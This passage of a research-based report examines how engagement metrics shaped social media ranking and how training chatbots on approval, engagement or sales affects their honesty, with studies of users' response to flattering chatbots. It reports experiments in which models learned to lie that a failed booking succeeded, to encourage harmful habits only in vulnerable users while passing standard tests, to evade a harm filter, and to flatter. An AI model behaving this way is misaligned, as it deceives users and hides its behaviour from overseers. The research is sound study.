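The same metrics also affected people's pay. *YouTube Now Tracks 'Quality Watch Time'* (Bergen and Shaw, 2019) reported that YouTube used its corporate metrics as targets for most business and technical decisions, from staff pay to the recommendation software. To act on doubts about the value of watch time, an engineer would have had to work against the company's stated goal and risk lower pay.

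The target's influence on particular decisions is harder to establish. In February 2018, a video that called survivors of the Parkland school shooting "crisis actors" spread on YouTube's trending page. Policy staff proposed limiting the page to vetted news sources, and management refused. The Daily Herald's source for this didn't know why but said YouTube was trying hard at the time to increase viewing of news, which is a plausible but unconfirmed motive.

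A former employee said that at the end of 2017 YouTube had fewer than 20 people in trust and safety, the unit that oversees content policy, and that the team had to "fight tooth and nail" for more. YouTube replied that the unit had since grown significantly, without giving a number, and that 10,000 people across Google were working on content problems. One anonymous account isn't enough to show that the billion-hour goal kept the team small. Still, a unit whose work tended to reduce viewing would have struggled to justify its budget under a goal that outranked revenue.

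Executives could also reject plans to reward engagement. YouTube's engineers spent at least a year on Project Bean, a plan to pay video makers according to how many people watched and for how long. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, rejected it in October 2017. Two people familiar with the discussion said he worried in part that it would strengthen "filter bubbles", in which viewers see only what they already believe. A third said he rejected it because the payments were too complex.

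YouTube has kept revising its measures. In a 2021 account of its recommendation system, YouTube described "valued watchtime", which includes only videos that viewers rate four or five stars out of five in a survey. Most people never fill in the survey, so a model predicts what they would have answered. Valued watchtime should exclude an evening that a viewer regrets spending on random clips.

Measuring viewer satisfaction doesn't catch false beliefs. Becca Lewis, a Stanford researcher, told Bergen and Shaw that the latest videos from Red Ice TV, a channel that critics accuse of promoting white supremacy, had over 30 times more likes than dislikes. Those viewers were satisfied, and Goodrow conceded that the same is true of people who enjoy videos claiming that the Earth is flat. YouTube therefore has human evaluators judge the accuracy of news and science videos and trains software on their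 judgements, which can override the viewers' ratings.

### Facebook's points for reactions and comments

Facebook's best-known ranking change began as an attempt to improve the product for its users. In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg announced that the News Feed would favour posts that prompted interaction between friends and family over posts from businesses and the media. Facebook called the new goal "meaningful social interactions". According to CJR's *Journal series reveals concerns, inaction at Facebook* (2021), one of Zuckerberg's reasons was research suggesting that content from brands and publishers did less for users' well-being.

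The company had to turn that phrase into numbers. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reported from internal documents that, from 2017, the company's ranking algorithm treated an emoji reaction such as "love", "sad" or "angry" as worth five likes. The Wall Street Journal (2021) reported that a substantial comment was worth 30 likes under the points system for the 2018 change.

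Two invented posts show the effect of those weights. A photograph of a new baby gets 100 likes and two substantial comments, for a score of 160. A post about a local political dispute gets 20 likes, 20 angry reactions and 10 substantial comments, most of them hostile, for a score of 420. The political post scores more than twice as high, although far fewer people liked it, because the system counts hostile and kind comments as equally meaningful.

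The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight* quoted a Facebook employee who warned that favouring reactions could fill feeds with controversial posts and lead to more spam, abuse and clickbait. The company's own researchers later wrote that the 2018 change was making the News Feed "an angrier place". Slashdot's excerpts from the Journal's article mention an internal report in which political parties, including some that had adapted by shifting to negative messages, worried about the long-term effects on democracy. Zuckerberg resisted some of the proposed fixes because he feared they would reduce engagement.

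That last detail is more revealing than the weights, which could have been a mistake. Executives knew about the objection and still counted the usage metric against the remedy. Facebook later corrected part of the formula by cutting the weight of the angry reaction to zero.

In defense of Facebook's formula, the Cato Institute reasonably pointed out that all the emoji reactions got the same fivefold weight and that people used "love" about 25 to 30 times as often as "angry", so love earned far more points in total. But the feed ranks individual posts, and most reactions to a provocative post may be angry. The overall totals don't show which posts moved up. Much of the effect could also have come from comments, which the formula counted regardless of the writer's mood.

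Andy Stone, a Facebook spokesman, told the Journal that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, since some partisan ones had been growing for decades before platforms like Facebook existed. That fairly answers anyone who blames Facebook for polarisation as a whole, but it doesn't contradict the researchers, who complained about the tone of the feed.

### What Twitter users thought of their feeds

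Internal memos don't settle whether people wanted an angry feed. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) asked users of Twitter, now X, about this in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, published in PNAS Nexus in 2025.

Researchers recruited 806 American users over two weeks in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person, and covered the page so that nobody read them in advance. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. They mixed the two sets in random order and asked what emotions each tweet expressed, how it made the reader feel, and whether the reader wanted to see tweets like it. Because each person judged both sets, differences between users couldn't explain the results.

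The table gives the difference between the engagement ranking and the most recent tweets, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's anger after political tweets | +0.37 |
| Reader's feeling about the other political side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
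| Reader wants such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

On a bell curve, a shift of 0.47 standard deviations would make the average ranked tweet angrier than about 68% of the recent ones. Readers slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, but they liked the ranked political tweets less than the recent ones. In Twitter's own A/B tests, people had spent more time on the site with the ranking, so for political tweets the usage metric conflicted with what users said they wanted.

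Asking people what they want had a drawback too. Milli and colleagues re-ranked about twenty tweets for each person by stated preference. The new feed was less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards opponents barely changed. When surveyed, people may ask for content that agrees with them, which matters for chatbots as much as for feeds.

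The audit's participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and reading twenty tweets for a survey differs from scrolling. GPT-4, an AI model, also labeled the content of the tweets, with similar results, which makes it less likely that the participants' own politics produced the pattern. The audit compared feeds on a single occasion, so it can't show the effects of reading them for months.

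A newer study in *PNAS* suggests that X's algorithm still puts engagement above all else when it fills the main feed, according to 404 Media's *X’s Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). The algorithm also showed more rage-bait to people who called themselves Democrats, for reasons the study left unclear.

### Court documents and the case for the platforms

Lawsuits have brought out more internal company documents in 2026. The Markup's *‘We’re basically pushers’* (2026) reported in January that cases in California's state and federal courts were unearthing documents that embarrassed technology companies. In August, a group of US states opened their case against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, in Oakland. The Irish Times' *US states accuse Meta of hiding research on teen social media addiction* (2026) quoted one document that called young users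 "the best ones" and another that described teenagers as "hooked". Another trial involving Meta, with Snap as a co-defendant, reached jury selection in the autumn. CBS News' *Jury selection begins in Meta and Snap trial over social media addiction* summarised the plaintiffs' claim that features such as endless scrolling kept them hooked and damaged their mental health.

These courtroom phrases could help persuade a jury, but they are weak evidence about targets because they only show how some employees talked about users. Stronger evidence that a time-spent goal changed the product would be a document tying the goal to a particular launch or to a safeguard that managers refused. The accounts of Zunger's proposal and of Zuckerberg's resistance to fixes come closer to that.

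The platforms' strongest evidence comes from measuring usage after demoting bad content. When YouTube demoted salacious and tabloid-style videos, watch time rose 0.5% over two and a half months compared with leaving them alone. YouTube also said that flat-earth videos get far fewer views on average than videos saying the Earth is round. If this pattern holds generally, a company that competently pursued watch time would have suppressed this material even without an ethical motive.

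Around early 2018, however, a YouTube employee grouped "alt-right" videos into a hypothetical category and found that its engagement was comparable to that of music, sports and gaming. Both findings could be accurate, since most viewers may dislike extreme videos and leave while a small audience watches enough of them to make the category large. Demoting extreme videos would then raise total watch time in some cases and lower it in others, and a company would have to try it to find out which.

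Outside research has also weakened some of the larger accusations, including the common claim that YouTube's recommendations led people down "rabbit holes" to political extremism. Later studies that Milli and colleagues reviewed found that viewers often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites. A 2023 experiment they also reviewed found that Facebook's and Instagram's ranking algorithms had no significant effect on users' hostility to the other party over periods of up to three months. The experiment compared users on platforms where ranking had already influenced what people posted, so it couldn't measure that influence.

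A study of seven platforms, summarised by NYU Stern, found that users' own choices about what to amplify explained much of the problem with low-quality news. Similar patterns appeared on platforms that don't rank by engagement. Jennifer Allen, who co-wrote the study, concluded that the algorithm "isn't necessarily worsening the problem".

Platforms also seem able to avoid some of the harm without becoming less enjoyable. Northwestern University's *Researchers found that diversifying social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026) described an experiment that compared engagement-based, chronological and "diversified" feeds. The diversified feed gave less prominence to very frequent posters and toxic posts, and more to constructive conversation. The team analysed about 20 million posts over two months. The diversified feed reduced exposure to toxic content, and people enjoyed the platform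 as much as before.

The evidence supports a fairly narrow criticism of engagement ranking. This ranking made feeds angrier than they would have been if based only on whom users chose to follow, and companies were slow to fix this when they feared that usage would fall. Researchers have had a much harder time finding lasting effects on what people believe or how much they hate their opponents.

### From choosing posts to writing replies

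A social platform's ranking system selects from content made by other people, but a chatbot writes its own replies, so a company that tunes it to a usage metric is tuning how the product itself behaves. Some of the platforms' experience still transfers easily. A chatbot that misunderstands a request or leaves out half of the answer can lead a user to send more messages and use more tokens, much as Bing's bug led users to make more queries.

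Bing's remedy of tracking sessions per user would work less well for chatbots. People mostly return to a search engine because it finds things, but they could return to a chatbot for flattery as well as useful advice, and the metric would count both equally.

Google could also rely on its users to learn. Someone who clicks on a bad ad sees within seconds that the page is useless, and after enough bad ads he stops clicking. The café owner who got the flattering reply might not discover his mistake for a year, and by then he might blame something else, such as the rent. A three-month test of the kind Hohnhold and colleagues ran would detect little of that disappointment.

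Chatbots may not go wrong in the same way as feeds. Social media posts are often about other people, which gives a ranking system plenty of hostility to amplify, whereas a chatbot usually talks with one person and has many opportunities to please them. Even specialists predict these effects poorly. Milli and colleagues had expected Twitter's ranking to make readers happier and less angry, because platforms test their rankings on retention, but found that it made readers both happier and angrier. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether usage metrics reward flattery in chatbots.

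Corrections also work differently in language models. YouTube could stop recommending a class of videos, and Facebook could set one ranking weight to zero, without changing the videos or posts. Flattery in a language model can turn up in a reply on any subject, so engineers can't demote it as a separate item. Removing it generally means changing the model's instructions or retraining it, which may also affect its warmth or helpfulness.

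An AI company has more control over what its product says than a social platform does. YouTube depended on what strangers uploaded, and Facebook had to wait to see how political parties would respond to its ranking formula. A chatbot's developer can write down how the chatbot should treat people and train it towards that description. But a model adapts to a badly chosen reward much faster than a political party does.

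## Experiments that train models on approval, engagement or sales

Since 2023, researchers have trained or steered language models using proxies for popularity such as conversation length, thumbs up from users, and the choices of simulated shoppers and voters. One company ran its experiment on real customers but measured only how much they used the product. The other experiments checked for lies, errors or flattery, but none trained on the behaviour of a live product's users. The evidence that usage metrics damage a model's character therefore comes mostly from simulations.

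### A companion app that selected for return visits

Chai Research runs an app on which people chat with characters designed as friends, mentors or fictional figures. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company used its customers' behaviour to choose the chatbot's replies. Retention is known too late to score a single reply, so the researchers used what people did immediately after each one. They treated a reply as engaging if the user sent more messages, and as a failure if the user pressed the button for a different version.

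They trained a small model on millions of these cases to predict how users would react. The chatbot, GPT-J, stayed the same. It wrote four replies at each turn, and the app showed the user the one with the highest predicted score.

The company tested three versions of the scoring model on separate groups of new users for 30 days. The table compares each version with the same chatbot without scoring.

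| What the scoring model predicted | Conversation length | Retention on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative gains. If 10% of users would have come back on day 30 anyway, a gain of 30.3% would raise that to about 13%.

Conversation length was a poor guide to retention. Of the three versions, the one that selected replies to keep people talking had the longest conversations but the smallest gain in retention. Selecting replies that people didn't reject produced twice the gain in retention but barely lengthened conversations. A company that targeted conversation length would have picked the version that was worst at bringing people back, much as Bing's old target would have rewarded bad search results.

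Star ratings were even less useful. Users gave the full four stars to 84.3% of the messages they rated, so the ratings did little to distinguish good replies from excellent ones. A scoring model trained to predict four-star ratings had no clear effect on conversation length, while one trained to predict ratings of three stars or more increased it by about 10%.

Irvine and colleagues did not measure honesty, flattery or harm, so their results cannot show what kind of reply brought people back. GPT-J is a weak model, so many of the rejected replies may have been dull or incoherent, and rejecting those would be no loss. The paper also reads like a company's draft, with placeholders for some of the numbers. But it showed early on that a company can use engagement data to score individual replies, and that choosing replies by that score can raise retention substantially. The researchers planned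 to repeatedly retrain both the chatbot and the scoring model on the latest conversations.

### Learning which users will reward bad advice

Training a model on approval can teach it new behaviour, whereas Chai's method could only choose among replies the chatbot already produced. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied what such a model learns. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and used other language models to play the users and rate its replies. After each round of conversations, they trained the model to give more replies like those the users had rated highly and fewer like those they had rated poorly.

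In one setting, a user asked the model to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. The user couldn't see the failure and tended to give poor ratings when the model admitted it. Within a few rounds, the model learned to claim that the booking had gone through. In another setting, users who were tempted to drink, steal or stop seeing their friends wanted encouragement, and the model learned to give it.

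These results are less surprising than they sound, because the researchers had designed the simulated users to reward lies and bad advice. In a more informative test, only 2% of the users seeking personal advice were open to manipulation. Each conversation began with notes about the user's life and character, and in most runs the notes suggested that the vulnerable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful habits in those users while still giving the other 98% sensible advice. It did this even when the notes did not describe anyone as gullible.

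A company would find this hard to detect. If 2% of users were vulnerable and the model gave harmful advice to all of them and nobody else, harmful advice would appear in only 2% of conversations, so a guardrail metric averaged over all users would barely move. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between the original model and the one trained with 2% vulnerable users.

Targeting of this kind is less likely when paid staff rate the replies, because the model usually has no information about the rater. Users tell a chatbot about themselves, and the details that help it give personal advice can also indicate which users will reward flattery.

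The researchers tried two remedies. They first mixed standard safety data into the training, but this did little to reduce the harmful behaviour even when it made up 75% of the data. It did improve the model's scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests, which could have given a developer false confidence. They then had GPT-4o-mini, another language model, remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the model switched from lying to talking users out of their trips, which the filter didn't flag as harmful. For instance, the model asked users whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

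No real people took part in these experiments, so they cannot show how many users would give a thumbs up to encouragement to drink, or how often. Similar behaviour appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, so it is unlikely to be a quirk of one model. But the researchers gave user approval far more influence than a company normally would. When OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to its training in 2025, that data was one reward signal among several.

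### Sales, votes and engagement

Businesses may also train models to persuade people. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. The models worked from real product descriptions, candidate biographies and news articles, and were told to stay truthful. An audience of 20 simulated people chose between pairs of messages, and the researchers trained each model on the winners. In a second version of the training, the models also learned to predict what the audience thought of each message.

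The table gives the results for the second version. The win rate is how often the audience preferred the trained model's message to the original model's, so 50% would mean no improvement. Another language model, GPT-4o, judged whether each message misrepresented the product or contained disinformation.

| Task | Model | Win rate | False content before | False content after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
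| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

False content increased in five of the six cases. One sales pitch described a watch case as silicone, a detail that was not in the product description. A post about a bombing gave the death toll as 80, when the figure in the article was 78 or more.

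The paper's summary makes the effects sound larger and tidier than this. Its 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media is accurate for Qwen but amounts to about three more posts in every hundred. The summary also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, although these figures come from different training methods. The 14.0% is the increase from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more misleading pitches in every thousand. For elections, the summary pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rise in disinformation.

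Success and dishonesty did not always increase together either. Qwen's sales barely rose after training, yet it misrepresented products more often. Llama's posts became more engaging while their disinformation fell by more than a quarter. El and Zou compared the trained models only with the originals, so some of the change may have come from further training of any kind. A model trained on randomly chosen messages would have helped to separate that effect from the effect of training for sales or engagement.

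The gain in persuasiveness seems to carry over to people. El and Zou showed participants pairs of product descriptions, and they preferred the trained Llama model's description in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%). However, the participants were only saying what they would buy and didn't spend any money.

### What training for warmth does to accuracy

If users reward warmth, a company that trains on their approval will tend to make its models warmer. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, measured how making a model warmer affects its accuracy. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 responses from real chatbot conversations in a warmer tone, with instructions to preserve the meaning and the facts. They then trained five models on the rewritten responses and tested them on medical questions, general knowledge, common misconceptions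 and conspiracy theories.

The warm models' error rates were on average 7.43 percentage points higher than the originals'. The gap widened to 11 points when the user included a mistaken belief, for example by suggesting London when asking for the capital of France, and to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness. People who are upset or mistaken may be the ones who most need a correction.

Ibrahim and colleagues controlled for the effect of further training, which El and Zou did not. They trained three of the models on the same conversations with the responses rewritten in a cold style (direct, concise and unemotional). The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so further training alone could not explain the warm models' mistakes. The warm models also wrote shorter responses, but adjusting for length only reduced the gap in error rates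 from 7.43 to 6.99 points.

The warm models did about as well as the originals on broad tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest scored 8.6 points lower on one test. They also refused harmful requests at similar rates. A company that relied on those tests could have released the warm models without noticing that they had become less accurate in conversation.

These results suggest that making a model warmer reduces its accuracy, at least with this way of producing warmth. That would make k, the rate at which measured work displaces unmeasured work in Holmstrom and Milgrom's bonus formula, positive for warmth and accuracy. The rewriting instructions explicitly asked GPT-4o to preserve accuracy, so the damage didn't come from researchers neglecting it. A team with unlimited compute could therefore have the same problem.

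The experiment included no user ratings, so it does not show whether users reward the style it tested. Ibrahim and colleagues also acknowledged that companies use more sophisticated training, and that messages combining an emotional disclosure with a factual question may be fairly rare. They suggested training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as skilled therapists' responses, but did not test this.

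### Where sycophancy enters

Sycophancy could come from the preferences people express, the criteria used to score a model, or the information a product gives the model about its user. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined all three at Meta. They counted agreement as sycophantic only when the model endorsed something it should have corrected or questioned.

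Bhattacharjee and colleagues began with three public datasets in which people had compared responses to the same message. People chose the more agreeable response more often, but only by a modest margin. It was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, in which paid workers acted as users, and 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote on responses. In Community Alignment, which recruited people in five countries to capture a range of values, it was 1.5 points. In many cases people preferred agreement when the user was right, so the researchers concluded that the data do not support the simple claim that human feedback teaches models to flatter.

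The results for Chatbot Arena are less reassuring, and its votes are the closest of the three datasets to a thumbs up in a real product. When the user made an invalid claim about a moral or personal matter, the margin in favour of the more agreeable response was 23.4 points. The margin was 3.4 points in HH-RLHF, and in Community Alignment people slightly preferred the less agreeable response. The effect of training on human preferences may therefore depend heavily on who gives them and how those people understand their task.

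A company can also use a language model instead of people to score the responses. For this part of the study, the researchers chose 20 values, such as supportiveness and empathy, because they seemed likely to favour flattery, and had the AI model Claude write scoring criteria for each. Their instructions never mentioned sycophancy, but the criteria Claude wrote for social harmony rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong."

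The researchers then trained a small Llama model on each set of criteria, and separately on criteria that favoured the opposite value. When training stopped after 1,000 steps, the models trained for the 20 values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for the opposites. The gap had been 0.3 points after 10 steps and 1.7 after 500. Values picked at random had effects in both directions, so the experiment is evidence that well-meant criteria can cause sycophancy, but gives little indication of how often they do.

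The largest effect came after training, when the researchers placed a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the question. Inappropriate agreement rose by 7 points on average across 14 models, with an increase of 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Somebody else's profile made little difference. A product team could therefore make a chatbot more sycophantic by giving it a memory of its users, even if nobody trained it on users' approval.

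However, the models differed from each other far more than any of these interventions changed them. Without a profile, their rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. Differences in how companies built the models presumably explain most of that range, but the study wasn't designed to identify those differences. It also involved no model training on the human preference data, and its users were synthetic, so the sizes of the three effects don't fairly rank the causes.

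### Whether the tests penalise good manners

Some researchers doubt that the usual tests measure sycophancy at all. They mainly dispute tests of social sycophancy, which includes excessive praise, validation and reluctance to criticise, usually on questions without a single correct answer. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) argued that common tests of social sycophancy also penalise receptiveness, meaning language that acknowledges another person's view while disagreeing with it.

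A receptive reply to the café owner might say that his wish to leave his job is understandable, then tell him that eight months of savings is too little. The reply is as candid as a blunt one, but it could score worse on a test that counts validation and indirectness.

Isley and colleagues checked this with posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. They scored replies that told the poster they were at fault, and found a correlation of 0.64 between receptiveness and social sycophancy. They then had a language model rewrite human replies to be more receptive without changing the verdict. The verdict stayed the same in 97.9% of cases, but the rewritten replies scored as considerably more sycophantic.

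In an experiment, 200 participants rated the receptive versions of human replies 1.5 points higher on a seven-point scale of quality and thought the poster would be more likely to listen to them. Participants who thought the poster was wrong showed the same pattern, so they weren't simply rewarding replies that took their side. Receptive versions of replies originally written by language models scored only 0.13 points higher, perhaps because the originals were already more receptive.

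To measure deference separately from manner, the researchers gave a model each dispute twice, once in the poster's own words and once as a neutral third-person account. They scored each pair of replies 1 if the model blamed the poster more in its reply to the neutral account, 0 if it blamed the poster less, and 0.5 if the blame was the same. An average above 0.5 means the model tends to blame people less when they tell their own story.

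Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.47 on this measure and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 0.49. When the researchers told the models to be more receptive, their scores rose to 0.56 and 0.54. This fits Ibrahim and colleagues' finding, since an instruction about manner also changed the substance. But when the models first reached a judgement and then revised only the wording, they became much more receptive while their scores barely changed, at 0.48 and 0.50. A company may therefore be able to avoid the trade-off by separating the two steps.

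This criticism affects some of the evidence on sycophancy much more than the rest. A false claim that a booking succeeded is a lie however kindly the model puts it, and Ibrahim and colleagues counted wrong answers to questions with known answers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tried to address the problem by judging whether agreement was warranted. The criticism is most serious for studies that score tone in personal advice, where a model could appear to improve by becoming ruder. Isley and colleagues studied only moral advice, and their participants chose the reply they preferred without having to act on it.

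### Giving other people a veto

A user's approval leaves out the views of other people the advice affects. Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tried to correct this by changing the training signal in *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization*. In their method, a model lists the people with a stake in a situation, writes several possible responses, and judges whether each response is acceptable from each person's point of view. Training favours responses the model judges acceptable to everyone over those it judges unacceptable to at least one person.

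For example, a researcher asks whether he can have an AI write his reviews of other people's conference papers because he is so busy. The model might list the papers' authors, the conference official in charge and the researcher's partner as people affected. A response that tells him to put his own well-being first may please him, but the papers' authors would probably veto it.

After training with this method, models endorsed stated plans to cause harm 3.4% of the time, down from 34.4%. In disputes from the Reddit forum, they sided with 34.1% of the posters whom the forum had judged wrong, down from 75.0%. When the model was given two accounts of the same conflict, one from each side, it cleared both narrators 26.6% of the time, down from 62.9%. The training used neither correct answers nor a stronger model as a teacher.

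The trained models also made the opposite mistake more often, blaming posters whom the forum had cleared. The forum's verdict is a questionable standard, though. In Isley and colleagues' experiment, participants thought the poster was not in the wrong in 27% of the cases where both the forum's top reply and a language model had blamed the poster. The test with two accounts doesn't rely on the forum's verdict, although in some conflicts nobody is to blame.

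Training a model to stay neutral did not work as well as training it with vetoes. When one user admitted to cheating on a girlfriend, the neutral model replied that the user's feelings were valid without addressing what had happened. The model trained with vetoes called the cheating a betrayal of trust.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did not test whether people would keep using a chatbot that pushed back more often. A company that judged the method by retention might reject it, or might find that retention did not fall.

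### From training signals to budgets

All these experiments change how a model learns, what it knows about its user or which of its replies people see. Chai also used a usage metric to decide what to test further, which is closer to how a company decides what to launch. It normally ran the 30-day retention test only on scoring models that had beaten the previous best on conversation length. If Chai had applied that rule strictly, it could have excluded the model that predicted rejected replies. That model barely lengthened conversations but brought many more people back.

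None of the experiments varied how much compute a research team received, so they provide no direct evidence about budgets. A direct test would give comparable teams compute under different rules and compare the models they built. Without one, showing that usage-based budgets make chatbots more flattering requires separate evidence that those budgets lead teams to train on approval, or on a quality such as warmth that may go with it.

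## Whether people return to models that flatter them

A usage metric favours flattery only if people use flattering models more. Since 2025, researchers have partly tested whether they do in experiments with thousands of people, often by having them discuss personal problems with chatbots that either took their side or didn't. People tend to rate the flattering chatbot higher and say they are more likely to use it again. But the researchers paid their participants, and none of these experiments measured whether flattery makes people return to a product by choice.

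### After one conversation

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either approved of their actions or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people discussed a past conflict from their own lives for eight turns with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of their actions.

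The table gives the results of the live conversations on seven-point scales.

| Measure | Approving chatbot compared with disapproving one |
|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −0.49 |
| Quality of the replies | +0.46 |
| Trust in the chatbot's competence | +0.43 |
| Likelihood of using it again for similar questions | +0.61 |

The last figure is an increase of about 13%. Willingness to repair the conflict covers apologising, trying to improve the situation and changing one's own behaviour. Participants in the imagined disputes also wrote a message to the other person. Half of those who had received an approving reply apologised or admitted fault in the message, compared with three quarters of those who had received a critical one.

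These results show that people prefer a chatbot that sides with them to one that sides against them, which is narrower than showing that they prefer flattery. Some participants may simply have disliked being told off. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral chatbot for comparison, partly because people often took neutral replies as approval. The conflicts in the live conversations were also ambiguous, and neither chatbot had enough information to determine who was right. Part of the gap in participants' confidence could therefore come from the disapproving chatbot persuading blameless people that they were at fault.

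### Comparisons with a neutral chatbot

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, added the missing comparison with neutral replies. They used a second pass to remove any approving language left in the first version of these replies. In one experiment, 500 people had short conversations with a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, without labels, and chose which one they would most want to continue with. The flattering chatbot received 54.6% of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say it had understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

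The researchers also ran a three-week trial in which they assigned 1,364 people to one of the three chatbots or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it about personal matters. Many topics involved a questionable decision, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship, where approval could do harm.

People usually preferred to take such problems to friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale in the flattering group than in the neutral group. The difference appeared early and lasted throughout the trial. The flattering group also felt increasingly understood by the chatbot, even though it kept no memory between conversations.

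Flattery may also have made other people seem less satisfying. The flattering group rated their satisfaction with real social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 in the neutral group, although both groups spent the same amount of time with others. In a separate experiment with 592 people, those who had just talked to the flattering chatbot expected to need more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand the same problem. The effect was small, with the average person in the flattering group expecting more effort than about 57% of the neutral group.

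If friends come to seem like hard work, people might turn to the chatbot more often, and this harm would increase usage. The trial does not show that this happened. Of the people with a chatbot, 84.3% completed all 12 conversations, and drop-out did not differ significantly between the three versions. But the researchers paid people for their time and added a $10 bonus for finishing, so the trial was a poor test of retention.

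*LLMs as Oracles* (2026) examined how often people in a three-week study used a chatbot as an "oracle", for instance to interpret themselves and their relationships. This use rose significantly in the flattering group but not in the balanced one. However, a direct test found no difference between the two trends (p = 0.99), so the study gives no reason to think that flattery caused the rise.

### When people like a chatbot less but want it more

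Preferences can change over weeks. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) followed 2,028 British adults who talked to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the internal activity of one model, Llama-3.1-70B, to make five versions that ranged from cold and formal to strongly "relationship-seeking". The friendlier versions joked, expressed emotion, talked about themselves and showed interest in the user. A usage metric might also reward this quality, which is different from sycophancy.

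In the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the distant ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the lead had shrunk to 4 points, because ratings of the relationship-seeking versions had fallen slightly and ratings of the distant ones had risen. At that rate the lead would have disappeared after about 11 more conversations, though the trial ended too soon to show whether it would. A one-week A/B test would have measured the lead near its peak.

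However, a longer test might not correct the error. The friendly versions left people sadder when conversations ended, and this difference grew over the month. People who used them also became more interested in seeking AI companionship in future, by 5.8 points on a 100-point scale compared with people who used the distant versions. In a parallel trial where people talked to the chatbot only once, there was no such difference a month later, so single-conversation experiments could easily miss the effect.

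Kirk and colleagues describe this as a split between liking and wanting. In Google's advertising experiments, people who had seen poor ads clicked less, so a longer test revealed their dissatisfaction. But if people keep returning to a chatbot they enjoy less, it will look like a success even in a long retention test. Using a friendlier version for the month of conversations brought no discernible benefit to emotional or social health and, on average, no measurable harm.

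People also liked friendlier models only up to a point. On a scale from −1 (most distant) to +1 (most relationship-seeking), appeal and attachment peaked at around +0.5. The researchers placed the median model released in 2025 at 0.28. A company that tuned this quality for engagement would therefore probably make its model friendlier than the median, but would have reason to stop well short of +1.

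People's preferences can change with the question they are asked. In *LLMs as Oracles*, people chose between ordinary replies and retrained models' replies to personal questions. They preferred the ordinary replies when asked only for their immediate preference. When asked to take self-discovery into account, they chose the retrained models' replies more often, but not often enough to establish a majority.

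### Heavy use in the OpenAI and MIT studies

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a 28-day trial of ChatGPT use with 981 people, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally expressive voice, and to personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their choice.

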